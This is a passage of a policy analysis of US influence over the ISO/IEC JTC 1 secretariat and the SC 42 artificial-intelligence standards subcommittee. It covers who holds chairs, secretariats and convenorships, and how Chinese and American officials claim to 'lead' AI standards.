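ANSI nominates the chair of JTC 1, helps to judge consensus and has a say in how the committee handles comments. American officials have taken such powers seriously when other countries held them. Christopher Krebs, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told the Senate that people from Chinese companies held key positions in two telecommunications standards bodies and might get those bodies to favour the companies (quoted in Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021, *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*). If he was right, American positions in JTC 1 should also have some value to the United States.

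*America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, rejects this way of judging influence, arguing that holding leadership positions "does not equal power and influence". ITIF accepts that a chair can shape the agenda, the order of speakers and how meetings run, so the disagreement is about how much these powers matter when all the other participants can object.

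Baron and Kanevskaia studied whether people become chairs because of their own record or because of their employer. They looked at two bodies outside JTC 1: 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols. They collected 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people over two decades or more. For each vacant post, they compared the person appointed with the people who had attended meetings in the previous year.

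Between 2014 and 2017, employees of the 20 most active companies made up 52% of attendees at 3GPP but 82% of its chairs. Much of this gap reflected experience, since chairs had attended about twice as many meetings as other participants. Once Baron and Kanevskaia accounted for experience, expertise and each company's general involvement, working for one of the five most active companies made no clear difference to the chance of becoming a chair at 3GPP. But at the IETF, an employee of one of those five was still about twice as likely to become a chair as a comparable employee of the next fifteen.

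This result is surprising, because people at 3GPP openly represent their companies, while the IETF is open to any interested individual. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that rules for balancing interests may protect merit better than openness does. For example, 3GPP requires successive chairs of a working group to come from different regions if another candidate is available. JTC 1 has no such rule, and its chairs have been American since about 2008, so the reassuring result from 3GPP may not apply to it.

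The study has other limits. It explains who gets the post but not what chairs do with it. Qualcomm, which is one of the five companies, and Intel have both helped to fund the research centre where Baron works.

*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), a later chapter by the same researchers, also covers the rules of two more bodies. It describes several cases in which participants accused a chair of favouring an employer. In the IETF cases, the appeal bodies found no conflict of interest. The chapter also notes that chairs can delay or stall a group's discussions, which would be hard to prove in an appeal.

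### How many positions the United States holds

If ANSI's undated list is still correct, the United States holds seven of the 24 subcommittee secretariats (29%). At the end of 1975 it held five of the 14 under TC 97 (36%), so its share has fallen only modestly in half a century. The list covers only American secretariats, so it doesn't show how many of the other 17 China holds.

Figures for ISO and IEC as a whole show a much larger change. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024), a report from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, counted positions from two decades of annual reports and archived web pages. China's committee secretariats and working group heads in ISO rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, the third-highest total. The American total has declined since about 2015. In IEC, China had 15 secretariats in 2024, the United States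 had 27 and Germany had 38.

Barrett attributes most of China's rise to its growing economy and output of new technology. Wealthy countries still held 84% of the ISO positions in 2023, and European ones held more than their patents and scientific papers would predict. He finds no sign so far that any country has captured either organisation, though he thinks the risk could grow. China and the United States both sit on the two boards that allocate secretariats.

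The number of countries that can outvote the United States in JTC 1 has grown too, according to figures from ISO/IEC JTC 1:

| Year | P-members | O-members | Subcommittees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 25 | 12 | 16 |
| 2010 | 36 | 52 | 18 |
| 2018 | 32 | 67 | 22 |
| 2021 | 35 | 65 | 22 |
| 2024 | 41 | 62 | 23 |
| 2025 | 49 | 58 | 24 |

Most of this growth is recent. P-membership was lower in 2018 than in 2010, then rose by 17 in seven years. Some of the new P-members were probably observers before, since the number of O-members fell over the same period. The United States had one of 25 votes in 1996 and now has one of 49.

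### Whose interests the secretariat serves

ANSI must run the secretariat in a purely international capacity, but it does not always describe the leadership of JTC 1 in those terms. Its *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described Philip Wennblom of Intel as chairing JTC 1 "on behalf of the United States". This may just be careless wording in a news item aimed at Americans, but a chair is supposed to set national loyalties aside, and a suspicious foreign delegate could reasonably quote the phrase.

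Even a secretariat biased toward the United States would need to know which outcome served American interests. American companies were on both sides of the dispute over Office Open XML. The US branches of foreign companies also vote in INCITS, so the American position may partly reflect what a Japanese or German manufacturer wants. Many technical questions may affect the interests of particular companies without involving any national interest.

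American multinationals could also take part through other countries' delegations. Barrett imagines an American company with experts in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney. It could pay for each of them to join a different country's delegation. He does not suggest that such experts would put their employer first, but nobody publishes good data on who employs or funds delegates.

If companies do use their foreign offices this way, American industry has more influence in JTC 1 than the single American vote suggests, and it would have that influence whoever ran the secretariat. Counting American secretariats could therefore underestimate the influence of American companies and overestimate that of ANSI.

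The premise is more plausible if "American interests" means something modest. ANSI's staff know the rules and the delegates, and they have a non-voting seat on the board that decides the US position. They can tell American companies how a proposal is likely to fare without breaking any duty of neutrality. The United States also has an interest in JTC 1 working well, since its companies sell IT products around the world, but other countries share that interest and another competent secretariat could serve it.

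### Whether the standards come out differently

The secretariat cannot pass a draft on its own, because national bodies have to vote for it. This is the main reason to doubt that the secretariat changes many standards.

*Global Rivalry* argues that bodies with equal national votes are "extremely prone to lobbying", because a strong company or country can recruit others to its side. This is a reason not to rely too much on voting rules. A multinational company is well placed to recruit others in this way, but it does not need the secretariat to do so.

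Political scientists have put more weight on how countries organise standard-setting at home. Mattli and Büthe's *Setting International Standards* asked whether technical reasoning or power decides international standards. Their later book, *The New Global Rulers*, concludes that standard-setting is highly political but that influence does not simply follow economic power. Influence depends on whether a country's standards organisations can supply information in time and present a single national position. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), published in The Regulatory Review, they describe this as how well national organisations "complement" the international ones.

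On this theory, INCITS probably matters more than the secretariat. ANSI accredits many separate organisations to write American standards, which makes it hard for the United States to present a single position. In information technology, though, INCITS forms most US positions, if its members can agree. The secretariat may give the United States information slightly earlier, but it has to send documents to all members, which limits the advantage.

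*The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation based on a new database of ISO's work, also finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive standardisation at ISO. This makes it less likely that technical merit alone decides the outcome. The dissertation does not isolate the effect of holding a secretariat.

A good test would compare a subcommittee's standards before and after its secretariat moved, as SC 6's did from the United States to South Korea in 2001. Researchers could check whether American proposals became less successful, but the result would be hard to interpret because American companies were probably losing interest in SC 6 anyway. For now, the best evidence that a secretariat can affect an outcome is the JTC 1 secretariat's decision in 2007 to let the vote on Office Open XML go ahead.

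Even a large effect within JTC 1 would cover only part of the field. Industry consortia, groups of companies that write standards together, began to spread in the early 1990s after a change in US antitrust law. JTC 1's own history mentions an estimate of about 600. Some send finished specifications to JTC 1 for approval. By 2017, according to ANSI, JTC 1 had recognised 13 organisations for this purpose and approved more than 200 of their specifications. The secretariat could affect whether JTC 1 endorsed these specifications, but the organisations had already written them.

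The consortia also weaken the case that the United States needs JTC 1. *Global Rivalry* finds that people from Western countries are still a significant majority at 3GPP, the IETF and the group responsible for Wi-Fi. An American company that dislikes JTC 1's terms can often take its proposal elsewhere. Countries that want a standard formally backed by national bodies have fewer alternatives.

### How the United States came to run SC 42

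SC 42, the subcommittee for artificial intelligence, is a useful test because the United States has held both its secretariat and its chair from the start, and because governments care about the subject. No single country appears as the proposer in the papers that IEC (2017) sent to its management board. A JTC 1 group on emerging technologies had done an initial study of AI before JTC 1 unanimously approved a resolution to create the subcommittee at its Vladivostok plenary in October 2017. The same resolution gave the United States the secretariat and named an American, Wael Diab, as chair.

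Eighteen countries approved the resolution, including China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. No rival offer appears in the papers. Lisa Rajchel, who ran the JTC 1 secretariat for ANSI, completed the form used to ask the boards of ISO and IEC to confirm ANSI's new role. The members had already made the decision and it was her job to submit it, though this looks awkward.

China seems to have wanted a share of the leadership. The resolution noted China's interest in a vice-chair position and its offer to host the first meeting. China hosted that meeting in Beijing in April 2018. But the lists of current and former officers in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) include no vice-chair from any country. China instead led a study group on computational methods, and then the working group that replaced it.

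ANSI could not decide the subcommittee's scope alone either. ISO's technical management board at first excluded societal concerns from SC 42's work. At the Beijing meeting, the members asked the board to reconsider, and it agreed, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024).

Diab is still chair, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. That is more than nine years after the subcommittee's first meeting, so either he has an exception to the usual limit or ISO counts from a later date. The membership has roughly doubled since January 2019, when Diab (2019) listed 22 P-members in a presentation. The 2024 business plan gives the number as 40 in one place and 45 in another.

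### Who leads the AI standards

Below the chair, Americans hold few of the leading positions in SC 42. Its working groups do the drafting, and each has a head, called a convenor. In November 2024 the five main groups had convenors from five countries:

| Working group | Convenor's country | One of its standards |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1, foundations | Canada | ISO/IEC 42001, managing AI in an organisation |
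| WG 2, data | United States | ISO/IEC 5259-4, processes for data quality |
| WG 3, trustworthiness | Ireland | ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems |
| WG 4, uses of AI | Japan | ISO/IEC 5338, the life cycle of AI systems |
| WG 5, computational methods | China | ISO/IEC 5392, knowledge engineering |

SC 42 also shared five joint groups with other committees. The convenors it supplied for them came from the United Kingdom, Japan, Italy, France and Switzerland.

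Project editors, who are responsible for the text of a particular standard, were similarly spread across countries. In October 2019 SC 42 reappointed editors for 13 projects, two of which had American editors. A year later it reappointed editors for 11 projects, none of which had an American editor. British editors had four, German and French editors had two each, and Indian, Japanese and Chinese editors had one each. These lists leave out newly approved projects, so they are only a sample.

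ISO/IEC 42001 is probably SC 42's best-known standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI systems it develops or uses, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in 2019, approved the project plan in 2020 and published the standard in December 2023. ANSI credited the United States with leading the effort, although the work took place in WG 1, whose only listed convenor is Paul Cotton of Canada. Both can be true, because a country can contribute the most experts or text without supplying the convenor.

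Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) uses "lead" just as loosely. It combines two of the figures that Sun Wei of China's market regulator gave on 24 November 2026 for the country's role in international AI standards. The Chinese-language account is more careful. According to Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, China has taken the lead (牵头) in developing 29 foundational standards, but has "coordinated and promoted" (统筹推动) the work on 49 others for particular industries.

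Neither report defines "lead". It could mean proposing a project, supplying its editor or heading the group that drafts it. The Chinese word for developing (研制) can also cover work in progress, so some of the 29 standards may not have been published.

The officials did not publish a list of the 29, which cover ISO and IEC generally, so it is impossible to tell how many belong to SC 42. In September 2024 SC 42 had 32 publications and 44 active projects. If all 29 were among these 76, China would lead 38% of them, which seems high given that it had only one editor in the 2020 sample. Fu names only one of the 29, ISO/IEC 5259-4. A Chinese editor was also responsible for an SC 42 report on computational methods, but the officials may not count reports as standards.

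Fu reports that China led ISO/IEC 5259-4, which was developed in a subcommittee with an American secretariat and chair. The two listed convenors of the responsible working group, one past and one present, are also American. If Fu's report is right, American leadership did not prevent China from leading a standard in a field where the two countries compete. It could still have affected which projects started or how quickly they moved, and the public record is too thin to rule that out.

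### What the US government wants and pays for

American policy has long left standards to industry, but the government has become more openly interested in them. According to Barrett, the 2023 national standards strategy aimed to increase participation by companies and agencies and to help American industry "compete on a level playing field". A July 2024 White House plan for carrying out the strategy promised incentives to take part. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for the United States to use its position in standards bodies to promote American approaches to AI and counter Chinese influence.

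ANSI can pursue such a policy through the American vote and American experts, but doing so as secretariat would break its duty of neutrality. The more openly the US government treats standards work as a contest with China, the more reason other countries have to watch ANSI's decisions closely. In 2023, ITIF warned against basing American strategy on counts of Chinese leadership positions, which it thought gave a misleading picture of influence.

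The government also has stronger tools than a committee secretariat. *Global Rivalry* describes how US export controls on Huawei limited the technical information that other participants could share with it. For a short time in 2019, chairs at 3GPP had to begin meetings with a statement about complying with those controls. *Global Rivalry* regards such measures as a threat to the openness that standards bodies depend on.

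Federal money for participation seems to be limited and indirect. Barrett says China has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or how many proposals they submit. He recommended that the United States clarify whether its research tax credit covers standards work. The United States had not done so by the end of 2024. NIST's paid membership of INCITS gives one agency a say in the American position, but private companies have to pay for their own experts.
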